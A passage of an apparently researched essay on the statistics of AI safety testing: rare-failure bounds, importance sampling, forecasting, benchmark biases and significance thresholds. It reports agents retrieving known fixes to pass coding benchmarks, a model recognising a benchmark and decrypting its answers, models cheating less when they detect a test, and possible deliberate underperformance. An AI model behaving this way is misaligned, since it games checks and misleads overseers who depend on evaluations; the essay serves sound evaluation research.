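These bounds put all the risk of error on one side because the evaluator only worries that the true rate is higher. Software often returns a two-sided interval instead, and its upper limit is 3.6 percent for 100 trials with no failures at 95 percent confidence. With one failure, the one-sided bounds rise to about 4.7/n and 18/n.

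The bound can still allow many failures once the model is released. After 10,000 trials with no failures, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.03 percent. If the model received a million similar requests a day, a failure rate of 0.03 percent would mean 300 failures a day.

### Counting rare failures

Once failures turn up, an evaluator can try to measure their rate. As with the missing dots in Rose and Weimer's picture, the count has to average about 25 to be five times its own noise. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 trials, this takes 250,000 trials. To distinguish a model with that failure rate from one that fails twice in 10,000 trials, also at a ratio of five, the evaluator needs about 750,000 trials for each model.

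One confirmed case is enough to show that a rare failure is possible. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs 30,000 trials without a failure. A standard as strict as the threshold of five requires about 150,000.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much harmful behavior a small number of trials can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the safeguards. They collected one answer to each request at temperature zero, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful.

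| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking can also change with the number of answers per request. At first, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per request, it had done so for more requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

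The right-hand column may overstate the danger, because the judge had 10,000 chances to make a mistake on each request. If it flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The experiment still shows that a single safe answer is weak evidence of what a model will do over thousands of attempts.

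Test prompts can also differ from what users actually ask. To address this, OpenAI takes real, anonymised conversations with an existing model and has an unreleased model write the next reply, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Using real conversations makes the trials more representative, but the evaluator still has to wait for failures to happen. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that the method loses precision when failures are rare enough.

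### Making rare failures common

An evaluator can reduce the number of trials by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They create an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity so that it is less likely to refuse. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and give each harmful answer a weight:

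weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers. Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and each was 5,000 times more likely under the unsafe version than under the original. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000, so their total weight is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answers.

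The weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate, so 250 harmful answers may give a less precise estimate than 250 ordinary failures would. To limit this variation, Angell and colleagues blend the unsafe version with the original and sometimes switch back to the original after the first part of the answer. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

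The comparison can't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures. Direct sampling used 10,000 answers per request, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about ten harmful answers and a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.18 percent. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers in the direct sample. They tested the method only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

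Even a precise estimate for one request may be a poor guide to similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. In an extreme case of item-sampling noise, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording.

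Eshra and colleagues use a method that needs only the model's replies. They score each reply for severity, keep the prompts that produced the most severe ones, and generate variations whose replies are at least as severe. They then repeat the process with a higher severity threshold. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Each stage involves only a fairly common event, so the method needs far fewer trials than waiting for the rare one.

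Eshra and colleagues tested the method on ten open models for excessively long and repetitive replies, and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length only. As few as 200 trials were enough to produce an estimate. However, the method makes its prompts by converting random numbers into text with a separate language model's vocabulary, so they don't resemble what people normally type. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour. The method also needs a severity score that rises gradually. If a model either commits a harmful act or doesn't, the evaluator can't tell which safe replies came close.

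### Forecasting beyond the test

Other methods extrapolate from small-scale measurements. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how dangerous the worst request will be among many more requests than the developer has tested.

Researchers first estimate each test request's chance of producing the bad behaviour, then fit a line to the ten highest values. The line relates the number of requests to the logarithm of the highest chance among them. For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.01 percent chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. The natural logarithm of the chance has halved, from about −9.2 to −4.6. If it halves again each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the worst request in 10,000 will have a 10 percent chance and the worst in 100,000 a 32 percent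 chance, both far higher than for any request in the test.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fits a single curve to all the requests did so 72 percent of the time.

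A developer can use a forecast with this accuracy to learn that a failure is likely to appear after release, but not to determine whether one model fails twice as often as another. Most of the misuse forecasts also concerned the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues forecast at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and assumed that users would keep making the same kinds of requests, which would not hold if attackers learned from their failures.

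A related problem is predicting how many requests will succeed at least once if each is repeated many times. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution. They fit the distribution to the results so far, then use it to calculate how many requests will succeed at least once in, say, 1,000 attempts. They also make more attempts at the requests that have succeeded least, because those determine how the total grows as attempts increase.

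Kazdan and colleagues checked the forecasts against 10,000 attempts at each item in sets of programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The forecasts were closer to the true results than those of earlier methods, one of which fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale and sometimes predicted success rates above 100 percent. But with 10,000 attempts per item, they couldn't check success rates below about 1 in 10,000. Developers with hundreds of millions of users would need to forecast for far more attempts.

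Any forecast of this kind also requires trying some of the requests more than once. Suppose an evaluator tries each of a million harmful requests once and gets a harmful answer to 1 percent of them. If every request has a 1 percent chance of working, nearly all of them will work at least once in 1,000 attempts. If 1 percent of the requests always work and the rest never do, the share that works will stay at 1 percent however many attempts are made. The evaluator's results would look the same in both cases, and testing another million requests once each would not help.

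Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. Except in special cases, overall results from a fixed number of attempts per item are consistent with a range of possible results for any larger number of attempts. They measured this range on four sets of results for mathematics and programming problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems that would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so ordinary sampling noise would widen them.

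More attempts per problem can narrow the range a lot. With 64 attempts, the range for the two sets of competition mathematics results narrowed to about 3 percent. Singh and Singh also checked the beta distribution that Kazdan and colleagues use. On three of the sets, its forecasts were 4.5 to 29 percent above the top of the range Singh and Singh estimated from the full data. On the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, it understated the share of unsolved problems by a factor of at least 85. In a test of harmful requests, where "solved" means the model gave a harmful answer, the same error would make the model look more dangerous than it is. A different mix of requests could produce the opposite error.

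### Scores near 100 percent

Tests that are too easy have the same problem as tests with rare failures, because only the few failed items carry information. In an example from outside safety, *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 35 space mission planning problems and checked whether each plan was physically possible. Agents based on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 produced valid plans for all 35, and one based on DeepSeek V4 Pro did so for 34.

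The single failure is almost no evidence of which agent is better, because if the two were equally reliable, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed. The two perfect scores don't show that those agents are equally reliable either, because 35 valid plans in a row only show, at 95 percent confidence, that an agent's true success rate is above about 92 percent.

The number of items needed rises quickly as scores approach 100 percent. Distinguishing pass rates of 98 and 99 percent at a ratio of five takes about 7,400 separate items for each model, and distinguishing 99.8 from 99.9 percent takes about 75,000. In both cases one model fails twice as often as the other, and the evaluator needs to see about 220 failures across the two models.

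Testing both models on the same items helps, but a ratio of five still requires at least 25 items that one model passes and the other fails. If one model passes every item on a 100-item test, the other has to score 75 percent or lower for the ratio to reach five.

If earlier models already pass almost all of a dangerous-capability test, a developer can't use that test to show that a new model is no more capable. The new model could be much better at harder tasks, but its score could barely rise. The developer needs harder items or a grading method that measures how good each answer is.

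A pass/fail mark can miss large differences in quality. In the planning test, Wang and colleagues also scored the quality of each valid plan, on a scale where the best conventional planning programs mostly scored between 60 and 96. On the five problems about taking paired images of the ground from different angles, every plan from the GPT-5.4 and Kimi agents was valid, but the GPT-5.4 agent averaged 68.9 and the Kimi agent averaged 0.25.

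## Errors that more runs do not reduce

More runs reduce only the errors that push the result up in some runs and down in others. A systematic error pushes the result the same way in every run, so it stays the same size while the standard error shrinks. The signal-to-noise ratio of a wrong result therefore grows with more runs.

### A bias of three points

Suppose the danger line on the imaginary troubleshooting test is 60 percent and a model's true pass rate is 61 percent. A fault in the test lowers the model's average score by 3 points, to 58 percent.

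| Independent trials | Standard error | Average gap below the line, divided by the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 points | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 12.8 |

With 100 trials, the model would score below 60 percent about six times in ten, and a careful evaluator would conclude very little from such a result. The average result reaches a ratio of five at about 15,000 trials. By 100,000 trials, the ratio is high enough to rule out luck as an explanation for the gap, but it does not rule out other errors, and the conclusion that the model is below the line is still wrong.

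If the same fault lowered every model's score by 3 points, it would cancel in a comparison between two models but would still distort a comparison with a fixed cutoff. But most of the biases that researchers have measured differ from model to model.

### Hardware

Agents that write software usually work inside a container, a sealed-off part of a server with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes tests in which the company varied those amounts on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard and that up to 6 percent of tasks were crashing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model. Its system shut down any container that exceeded the task's recommended resources, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short overruns.

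Anthropic then ran one Claude model on the same tasks, with the same harness, at six resource settings from strict limits to no limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent under strict limits to 0.5 percent with no limits, and the score rose by 6 points. The p-value was below 0.01, which means the signal-to-noise ratio was at least about 2.6 but not necessarily five, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

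Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain from extra resources. Between strict limits and three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1 percent but the score stayed within the noise, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. With still more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. The agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many data-science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The hardware therefore affects how the models rank as well as how they score.

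The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. At a pass rate near 50 percent, even this small difference would equal five standard errors after about 26,000 independent trials.

A hardware effect is noise if it varies from run to run, and bias if it consistently favors one side of a comparison. If memory runs short in only some runs, the effect is noise, and averaging reduces it. If one laboratory always uses strict limits and another never does, the resulting difference between the laboratories is bias, even though each laboratory's own runs agree with one another. The time of day can cause either kind of error. Anthropic staff have seen pass rates change over the day, probably because the servers are busier at some hours, though they haven't measured this. Spreading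 the runs over several days turns this effect into noise, whereas testing the first model overnight and the second in the afternoon biases the comparison.

Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the benchmark. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose resource limits that don't affect the score. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and outputs that exceed the length limit.

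### Broken tasks

A faulty task gives the same wrong mark on every run. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* looked for such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models make real changes to software and hidden tests check the results. Its public part has 731 tasks, and the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

An automatic filter first read the instructions, the hidden tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In one review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task. The first review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and the second found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's overall estimate is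 about 30 percent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any faults there would add to the total.

Some faults lower the score and others raise it. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct solutions. Some instructions leave out requirements or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little and accept unfinished work, which raises the score. With 30 percent of the tasks broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most 70 percent. The best score was 80.3 percent, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

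OpenAI uses capability results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it applies to models that could cause severe harm. Tests that reject correct work could make a model look less capable than it is and weaken the safety argument for releasing it. If tests accept unfinished work, OpenAI could take precautions against an ability the model lacks. Running the same tasks more times would make either mistake look better supported.

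In an earlier audit, described in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. The engineers could tell from the runs which problems were hard to pass, but they had to read the problems to find out why. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

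### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do by giving it good prompts, suitable tools and enough time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a pattern that the evaluation group Apollo Research had pointed out, in which models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once they have them. In a dangerous-capability test, poor elicitation makes the model look safer than it is.

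In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured how a spending limit affects scores on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges that each model attempted three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 74.4 percent with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. When the researchers rescored the same attempts, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures, its score fell to 55.6 percent. GPT-5.5 lost only 2.6 points because it solves most challenges cheaply. The lower limit therefore widened the gap between the two models from about 20 points to 36.

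The agents weren't told they had a budget, and might have used it more efficiently if they had been. The comparison still shows that a test with a small budget can understate one model's ability by almost 19 points and another's by very little. Someone who wants to misuse a model may be willing to use a larger budget than the evaluator did.

### Refusals counted as failures

In the same Cybench tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0 percent because refusals counted as failures. That score doesn't measure hacking ability, so Kassianik and colleagues treat it as a result about Anthropic's filters.

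On Cybench, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and scored 9.4 percent. That score equals 11 successes out of 117, so Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test, excludes refused runs from its pass rate. By that method, Sol's Cybench score would have been 100 percent. Neither figure is a good estimate of Sol's ability, because the first counts refusals as failures and the second covers only challenges Sol agreed to attempt, which may have been unusually easy.

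Kassianik and colleagues ran Sol again after OpenAI had verified their account, and it scored 87.2 percent. The date and possibly OpenAI's servers had also changed, so verification may not explain the whole increase. But a 78-point difference between two runs of a model with the same name is far larger than any sampling error on 117 attempts. Testing a helpful-only version, as Anthropic does for several biological tests, avoids the problem, but outside evaluators often can't get one.

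### Answers the model already has

A model may have seen the test items, or discussions of them, during training. This is called contamination, and it makes the score partly a measure of memory. Kassianik and colleagues checked for it with Boss of the SOC, a public competition from 2017 in which security analysts answer questions about an attack by searching computer logs. They gave the models the questions without the logs or any tools.

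| Model | Share of points with logs and tools | Share of points from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |

Two of the models could earn half the points without seeing any evidence. They may have remembered the answers or guessed some of them from the wording, and the experiment can't show which. Either way, Opus 4.8's lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5 in the full test is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better at investigating attacks.

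Agents can also look up the answers during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding company Cursor, which found that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix. The agent usually found the fix on the public web and sometimes in the project's stored history. When Cursor removed the history and cut off most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Some of the drop could come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, but the older Opus 4.6 lost the same access and its score fell by less than a point.

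Inflated scores on a dangerous-capability test can hide a real increase in danger, even though overestimating capability may seem like the safer error. This can happen if an older model scored well from memory and a newer one reaches the same score through skill.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. In a propensity evaluation, recognizing the test can distort the result even without an answer key, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will score well on every run.

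Telling models that they are being evaluated can affect similar models very differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent, so the gap between the two models doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. This was a quick experiment with a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

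Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to warnings or restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was right and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use. In contrast, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research company Goodfire that found models' safety scores are inflated when they say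 they are being tested.

An evaluator who doesn't know the direction of a bias can't correct for it. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the 43 percent could correspond to a large bias or to almost none.

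Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test may not catch every case either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models whose internal activity differed between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal was a poor guide to which answers did. (Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, so the signal may not be purely about testing.)

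More realistic tests should help. The replayed conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* are partly an attempt to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models, so the task itself may show the model that it is in a test. A model that deliberately underperformed would also bias its score, and more runs would not reveal the bias.

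### Varying the conditions

An evaluator can expose part of a hidden bias by changing the set-up on purpose. Suppose each reasonable combination of prompt, scaffold and hardware shifts the score by its own fixed amount. Someone who uses only one combination can't see the shift. Someone who uses several can measure how much the scores differ and count that as noise. For K set-ups and n independent trials in total:

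variance of the score = variance between set-ups / K + variance of one trial / n

Suppose a model's true score is 10 points below a danger line, its pass rate is near 50 percent, and its score varies between set-ups with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 10,000 trials in one set-up, the evaluator would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points and a ratio of about 20. But the variation between set-ups raises the real standard error to 3.04 points and lowers the ratio to 3.3. Dividing the same 10,000 trials among four set-ups lowers the standard error to 1.58 points and raises the ratio to 6.3. The evaluator would have to estimate the standard deviation between set-ups from only four scores, so the estimate would be accurate to within about 40 percent, but that is much better than assuming there is no variation.

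Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with no scaffold and with three different ones, and graded about 60,000 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options in the process, which affected the score. In a separate experiment, changing questions from multiple choice to open answers raised or lowered the score by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The two formats also used different graders, so the change reflects the whole procedure and not necessarily how the models behave.

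Averaging over models hid some of the largest effects. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the question-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator who tested these models in only one set-up could have reported a precise gap between them that was wrong by more than 35 points for another set-up.

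Gringras also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a single combined safety score would separate the models. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. Sixty thousand answers were not enough to show whether the combined score was useless or quite good, because they came from only six models and four benchmarks.

For a dangerous capability, the average score over set-ups can be the wrong number to report, because an attacker would look for the set-up that works best. In that case, the evaluator should develop the strongest set-up and test it again with fresh runs, since the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. The spread between set-ups is still a useful sign that a better one might exist.

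Varying the conditions does not reduce errors that all the conditions share. A hidden test that rejects correct code will reject it on any hardware and with any prompt, and a model that memorised the answers will usually still reproduce them. Somebody has to read the items and the transcripts to find those errors.

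## Whether five is the right threshold for a safety decision

Even with a reliable standard error, an evaluator has to decide how large a gap justifies action. A threshold as high as five makes sense if developers make so many comparisons that a lower one would produce more false alarms than they could handle. But a high threshold also misses real increases in danger, which may be worse than false alarms in a safety test.

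### Many comparisons

If a developer runs 20 safety tests on each of five checkpoints of a new model and compares every result with the previous model's, it makes 100 comparisons. Suppose nothing has really changed, and the developer flags any rise of at least 1.96 standard errors. Each comparison then has a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, so the developer will get 2.5 false alarms on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 percent.

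The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent, each of the 100 comparisons can carry a risk of only 0.05 percent, which requires a threshold of about 3.3 standard errors.

| Comparisons | Threshold that keeps the overall risk at 5 percent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
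| 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 |
| 170,000 | 5.0 |

The required threshold rises slowly with the number of comparisons and reaches five only at roughly 170,000. Comparing every pair of 20 models on 20 tests makes 3,800 comparisons, which requires a threshold of 4.2. Wang's study of more than 100,000 pairs of models is one of the few cases where five is about right. The correction for multiple comparisons is also stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap, as when five checkpoints of one model answer the same items.

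It can be hard to tell how many comparisons an evaluator has made. One who looks through 30 topics in a biology test and reports only the one whose score rose most has made 30 comparisons, even if the report mentions one.

Retesting is often better than raising the threshold. The developer could flag everything above 1.96, then retest only the flagged cases on fresh items with the same threshold. On average, 100 comparisons would then produce about 0.06 false alarms. A single test with a threshold of 3.3 gives about the same protection but misses more real changes. A true rise of 2.8 standard errors passes both rounds of the retesting method 64 percent of the time, but passes the single test only 31 percent of the time.

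### Why particle physicists use five

Particle physics has the best-known threshold of five. Physicists call a standard error a "sigma", and by convention they announce a discovery only if the signal reaches five sigma, which the background alone would produce less than about 3 times in 10 million. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), the threshold reflects experience with systematic errors and with the "look-elsewhere effect" (the physicists' name for the problem of many comparisons) rather than first principles.

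The same review quotes an early estimate that physicists should expect several 4-sigma flukes and hundreds of 3-sigma ones every year from all the graphs they inspect. A 4-sigma fluke has a chance of about 1 in 32,000. If "several" means four, physicists were looking in nearly 130,000 places a year, roughly as many as the 100,000 elements in the picture where Rose wanted to avoid false alarms. At that rate, a 5-sigma fluke would turn up about once in 28 years.

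Physicists also worry about errors they have underestimated. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) describes the threshold as "crude protection" against mistakes such as a poor model of the detector. Such mistakes often turned out to explain false discoveries. If the true uncertainty is twice the estimate, a 5-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma one, which chance alone produces about 20,000 times as often as a true 5-sigma result.

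This is a good argument for caution with AI scores too, since hardware and scaffolds can shift them by several points. But a strict threshold protects only against errors that create a false rise. If poor elicitation hides part of a real rise, a threshold of five makes it even less likely that anyone will notice it.

Louis Lyons, a particle physicist at Imperial College London and Oxford, thinks physicists should stop using five sigma as the threshold for everything. His 2013 paper, *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, suggests different thresholds for different searches, applied after some correction for the number of places searched.

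| Search | How surprising a discovery would be | Places to look | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | Not surprising | One | 3 |
| A deviation in the muon's magnetism | Surprising | One | 4 |
| The Higgs boson | Somewhat surprising | A range of masses | 5 |
| Supersymmetric particles | Surprising | Very many | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormously surprising | One | More than 8 |

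Lyons offered the numbers to start a discussion, not as rigid rules. By Lyons's reasoning, a result needs stronger evidence if it contradicts well-established theory, if it could have appeared in many places, or if systematic errors could easily imitate it. An effect in the neutrino search could appear in only one place, but Lyons would still ask for more than 8 sigma, because an undiscovered error is much more plausible than a particle that travels faster than light.

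Physicists have not always required five sigma either. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* describes how two experiments announced the discovery of the top quark when the chance of a fluke was 1 in a million for one (about 4.8 sigma) and 2 in a million for the other (about 4.6 sigma).

By Lyons's reasoning, a planned comparison between a new AI model and its predecessor belongs near the top of the table. New models are usually more capable than old ones, so a rise in a dangerous skill is hardly surprising. Choosing the test in advance also leaves only one comparison in which a rise could appear by chance.

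A result can also pass a fixed threshold and still be strong evidence against the alternative that the test was meant to detect. Lyons gives an example from counting particle collisions, in which one theory predicts 10 events and its rival predicts 100. A count of 31 is more than 5 sigma above the first theory's prediction, but it is still about 100 million times more likely under that theory than under its rival. The same can happen on a very large AI test. With 62,500 shared items, a rise of 1 point is about five standard errors. The rise is almost certainly real, but if the developer was worried about a jump of 10 points, the result is excellent evidence that no such jump happened.

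### What a strict threshold misses

Most safety tests are too small. For example, a new model's true score on a test of dangerous skills might be 10 points above its predecessor's, while the measured difference has a standard error of 6 points. That is roughly the standard error when two models that each pass about half the items attempt the same 70 items once.

Under a threshold of five, the developer acts only if the observed rise is at least 30 points. Chance would have to add at least 20 points to the true rise, which happens about once in 2,300 tries. A threshold of 1.96 requires an observed rise of about 12 points and detects the change 38 percent of the time. A threshold of 3.3, which suits 100 comparisons, detects it 5 percent of the time.

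Failing to find a significant increase is therefore weak evidence of safety on a test like this. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a 10-point rise and no rise are equally likely. If the result is not significant by the 1.96 rule, their probability of a rise should fall from 50 to 39 percent. If they learn only that the gap was less than five standard errors, it should fall to just 49.99 percent.

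The usual rule also rewards poor testing, because a developer who wants to report no significant increase is more likely to be able to do so with 70 test items than with 700.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Medical regulators deal with a similar problem when a company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, the company states the largest acceptable difference, called the margin. Afterwards, it calculates a confidence interval for the true difference, and the whole interval must be on the acceptable side of the margin. A draft EMA guideline also covers trials meant to show that a drug's risks are no worse, which is closer to what an AI developer needs to show.

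For a dangerous-capability test, the model passes if:

observed rise + 1.96 × standard error < largest acceptable rise

Suppose the largest acceptable rise is 5 points, and the new model scores 1 point higher than the old one. If the standard error is 6 points, the upper bound is 1 + 1.96 × 6, or about 12.8 points. The developer can't rule out a rise of more than 5 points, so the model fails. With 800 shared items and pass rates near 50 percent, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points and the upper bound to about 4.5, so a model with the same observed rise passes. In either case, a model whose true rise is exactly 5 points would pass 2.5 percent of the time.

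When the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to test more. If the new model is truly no more capable than the old one, the developer needs about 780 shared items for an 80 percent chance of showing that the rise is below 5 points. A threshold of five, which is lax when the evaluator has to prove danger, is very demanding here. Replacing 1.96 with five would raise the upper bound on the larger test to nearly 10 points, so the model would fail.

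A developer that requires a model to pass all of 20 tests doesn't need a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, because adding tests doesn't make it easier for a dangerous model to pass. But safe models will often fail. If results are independent and a safe model has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, it would pass all 20 only about 1 percent of the time. Raising the chance on each test to 99 percent raises the overall chance to 82 percent, but takes more than twice as many items per test. A correction is still necessary if the developer can keep testing new checkpoints until one passes. If ten checkpoints are all exactly at the margin on a single test, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 22 percent.

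Someone also has to choose the margin. The EMA says that no rule covers every clinical situation and that companies must justify each margin on medical and statistical grounds. For AI, this means working out how many extra points on a test would indicate that an attack had become noticeably easier, which is harder than calculating a standard error.

Small acceptable rises can also add up. Four successive models could each score 4 points higher than the one before, within a 5-point margin, and the last would be 16 points above the original model. In medical devices this problem is called biocreep, and MedDeviceGuide says regulators scrutinise it. The remedy is to compare every new model with the same original model, or with a fixed score that counts as dangerous.

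### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Any threshold trades misses against false alarms, so it makes sense to choose one by asking how much each mistake would cost. In the simplest case there are only two possibilities: a rise of a known size, or no rise at all. The evaluator should raise the alarm when:

probability of a rise × cost of a miss > probability of no rise × cost of a false alarm

The probabilities depend on the test result and on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Let d be the size of the feared rise in standard errors, π its probability before the test (the prior), and x the observed rise in standard errors. On the bell curve, an observed rise of x is e^(dx − d²/2) times as likely if the feared rise is real as it is if nothing has changed. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor, as Bayes' theorem requires, and solving for x gives:

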